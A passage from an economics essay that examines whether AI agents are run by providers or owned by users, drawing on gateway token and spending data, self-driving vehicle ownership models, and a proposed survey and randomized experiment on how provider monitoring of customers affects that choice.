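Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Closed models processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens. Open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance when they came out and cost 87 percent less to run, according to MIT Sloan. If users cared only about price and basic performance, more of them should have switched to open models.

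Business Standard (2026) reports that open-weight models processed nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and that the five models that processed the most tokens in June 2026 were all open-weight. Closed models still led when Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted requests instead of tokens.

Vercel, a cloud company, runs a similar gateway and publishes token and spending figures. The table combines data from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

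| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| Reported in October | Over 70% | No figure |

Shares of tokens and spending differ so much because people give cheap models the high-volume work. Suppose the furniture maker has an open-weight model sort 90 million tokens of supplier catalogs at $0.10 per million, and a closed model handle 10 million tokens of purchasing at $8 per million. The open-weight model processes 90 percent of the tokens but accounts for only $9 of the $89 spent, or about 10 percent. Neither percentage measures how much the work was worth. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so its figures leave out private discounts.

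Open-weight models' share of tokens depends heavily on whose customers are in the data. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the share at Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses, rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. The July share on Vercel's gateway was about five times as high as at Databricks. Constellation Research warns in *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* against treating one gateway's figures as market share, and Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Still, the share has clearly risen on all three services.

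The first edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covered seven months of use, put agents' share of all tokens at 59 percent, double the level six months earlier. In coding, the largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Figures for a single type of work come closer to testing the prediction, but these compare model developers and don't show who controlled the agents.

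An agent can also use an open-weight model without belonging to its user. Vercel bases its open-weight figures for July on four developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, that serve their own models at scale. If the furniture maker switched from Claude to DeepSeek through the gateway, its new provider could also change the model or cut off access. Lambert estimates the market mainly from Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, three startups that host open models for other companies. An agent that runs entirely on its user's machine sends no requests through a gateway, so the gateway's figures omit it and can't show whether user ownership rose or fell in 2026.

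Even so, a hosted open-weight model gives the user some of the protection of ownership. If the host raises its price, another company can run the same weights, whereas only Anthropic can decide who else may offer Claude. Vercel's customers seem willing to switch models. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four shifted at least a tenth of their use between models. Vercel describes switching as a one-line change, though the furniture maker would still have to test its instructions on the new model.

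### Self-driving cars and trucks

Self-driving technology makes it easier for one party to own a vehicle while another controls its software. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs its own fleet of robotaxis and sells rides. It has hired other companies to clean, charge and repair cars in some cities. In 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota that included exploring self-driving technology for privately owned cars.

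Tesla has proposed that private owners supply many of the robotaxis on its network. In 2019, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that owners would be able to add their cars to the network when they weren't using them, and that Tesla would take a share of the fares. Musk's main argument is that private cars stand idle for most of the week. But when Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it used its own cars.

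Developers of self-driving trucks have both operated trucks themselves and supplied driving systems for trucks their customers own. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025 with trucks it operated itself, but it planned for customers to own the trucks later and pay for the automated driver as a service. It has told investors that this would require much less capital. Kodiak supplied its driving system for trucks that Atlas Energy Solutions owns and uses to haul sand to oil wells.

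On-board computers helped trucking companies stop drivers from speeding and then taking long breaks, a problem that automated driving removes. An owner can still secretly neglect a truck by leaving its sensors dirty or postponing a repair. The developer can detect much of this remotely, even if it doesn't own the truck, and can refuse to let a badly maintained truck drive itself. Monitoring may therefore make it safer to let customers own the trucks, much as inspections let a hotel chain use franchisees.

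In both Waymo's fleet and Atlas's trucks, the developer supplies and updates the driving software. A customer who buys such a truck owns the machine but depends on another company for the part that makes the decisions, as does someone who runs OpenClaw with a hosted model. These cases are weak evidence about monitoring, though, because the companies explain their choices mostly by idle cars and the cost of buying vehicles.

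### Other reasons to rent or own

If providers did come to operate more AI agents, at least five other causes could explain it. One is that closed models may be better. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent earlier in 2026 and the best open model scored 67.9 percent (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of only three points on a general index in September. It estimated that open models can complete tasks of a given length about four months after closed models can. Mozilla thinks either kind is good enough for tasks under eight hours.

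This would push long and difficult jobs toward providers even if monitoring never improved. It is easy to mistake this shift for an effect of better monitoring, because long jobs involve more activity to monitor and providers may build better monitoring tools for them first.

Shared hardware is another possible cause. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guide *Local Models* advised users to buy at least two top-specification Mac Studios or the equivalent, for about $30,000 or more. Spread over four years, that is $625 a month, compared with the $480 that the furniture maker would pay for its rented purchasing agent. If each of the furniture maker's 100 monthly orders takes 15 minutes of computing, the machines would run for 25 hours a month and be idle more than 96 percent of the time. A hosting company that kept them busy 70 percent of the time could serve about 20 such firms, at a hardware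 cost of roughly $31 a month each.

Hosting would therefore be cheaper even without monitoring. But cheaper computers can make owning more attractive. If the machines cost $3,000 instead, the firm would pay about $63 a month to own them and might not care that they were idle.

Convenience probably matters a great deal to small firms. *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward* (Ahmed, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware, describes running OpenClaw with a local model on modest equipment. Carey reports that many large companies also still struggle to put open models into production, citing a Mozilla study that included a survey of 1,494 developers. A hosting company can solve this problem without offering a better model or monitoring its customers more closely.

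Regulation can favor either running an agent in-house or renting one. A bank that is barred from sending client records abroad has a reason to run its own agent, while a small firm may rent one to avoid the duties European law places on builders of high-risk systems. A new law would usually change behavior in one country from a particular date, so researchers can isolate its effect more easily than that of convenience.

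Finally, providers choose what to sell. A company that earns most of its money from renting a closed model won't publish the weights just because user ownership would create more total value. Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July with 30 percent of the tokens, so it would have a lot to lose by publishing its weights. Other companies may give away agent software because it increases demand for their models or chips. Monitoring can also be a result of these choices instead of a cause. A provider that already runs thousands of agents has more reason to invest in monitoring, just as trucking companies had more reason to put computers in trucks they owned.

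### A study that could separate them

Researchers could start by copying Baker and Hubbard's method. Every six months, they would ask several thousand firms what each agent does, who holds each layer of control, and what the provider can observe about how the firm uses it. The segments to follow might be as narrow as purchasing agents at small German manufacturers. The relationship to estimate would be:

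change in ln(P ÷ U) = a × M + b × Q + c × H + other factors

P is the share of agents that providers run, and U is the share that users own. M is the increase in the share of agents whose users' conduct the provider can monitor. Q is the change in closed models' lead on that type of task, and H is the change in how much cheaper hosting is than owning the hardware. If the monitoring argument is right, a should be positive even after allowing for Q and H. Comparing segments within the same country and period would remove most effects of new laws. The survey could also record how many hours each firm spent on setup.

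The effect might be small. If a were as large as in the trucking study and monitoring spread to 20 percent of the agents in a segment, the share of agents operated by providers would rise from 80 percent to only about 81.6 percent. Many segments would also have no user-owned agents at the start, which is the same problem as in the trucking segments without owner-operators.

The survey still couldn't rule out reverse cause and effect, so an experiment would be more convincing. A hosting company could offer new customers the same open-weight model and the same agent software in two forms, one that the company runs and one that customers install on their own machines. Because the model is the same, closed models' better performance can't explain the result. The prices and setup help would also be the same for everyone in the experiment, and the company would assign customers at random to three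 groups:

| Group | Monitoring tool | If monitoring favors the provider only when it runs the agent | If the tool works equally well anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 60% choose provider operation | 60% |
| B | Only with provider operation | 70% | 70% |
| C | With both forms | 70% | 60% |

The percentages are invented to show how to read the results. Comparing A with B would show whether monitoring leads more customers to have the provider run their agents when they can't get monitoring any other way. Group C would show whether that advantage remains when the provider can also monitor agents on customers' own machines. If the advantage disappeared, the case for provider ownership would depend on who had access to the monitoring tool, and sharing the logs would remove that case.

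The company must also attach financial consequences to what the tool measures, such as a discount for customers whose agents send few pointless inquiries and a charge for those whose agents send many. Otherwise customers would have no financial reason to behave differently, and the experiment would test only whether they like being monitored. The researchers should count the inquiries as well. If provider operation rose in group B but careless use did not fall, some other feature of the tool would more likely explain the rise, as with the dispatch computers in taxis.

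With about 350 firms in each group, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent at the usual significance level, but detecting a difference between 60 and 65 percent would take almost 1,500 firms in each. They should recruit firms that have not yet tailored an agent, because a firm with years of notes in one system may stay there however good the monitoring is. They would also need to follow the firms for at least a year or two, since a firm that chooses provider operation in the first month may not stop teaching the agent about its suppliers until the provider first raises prices.
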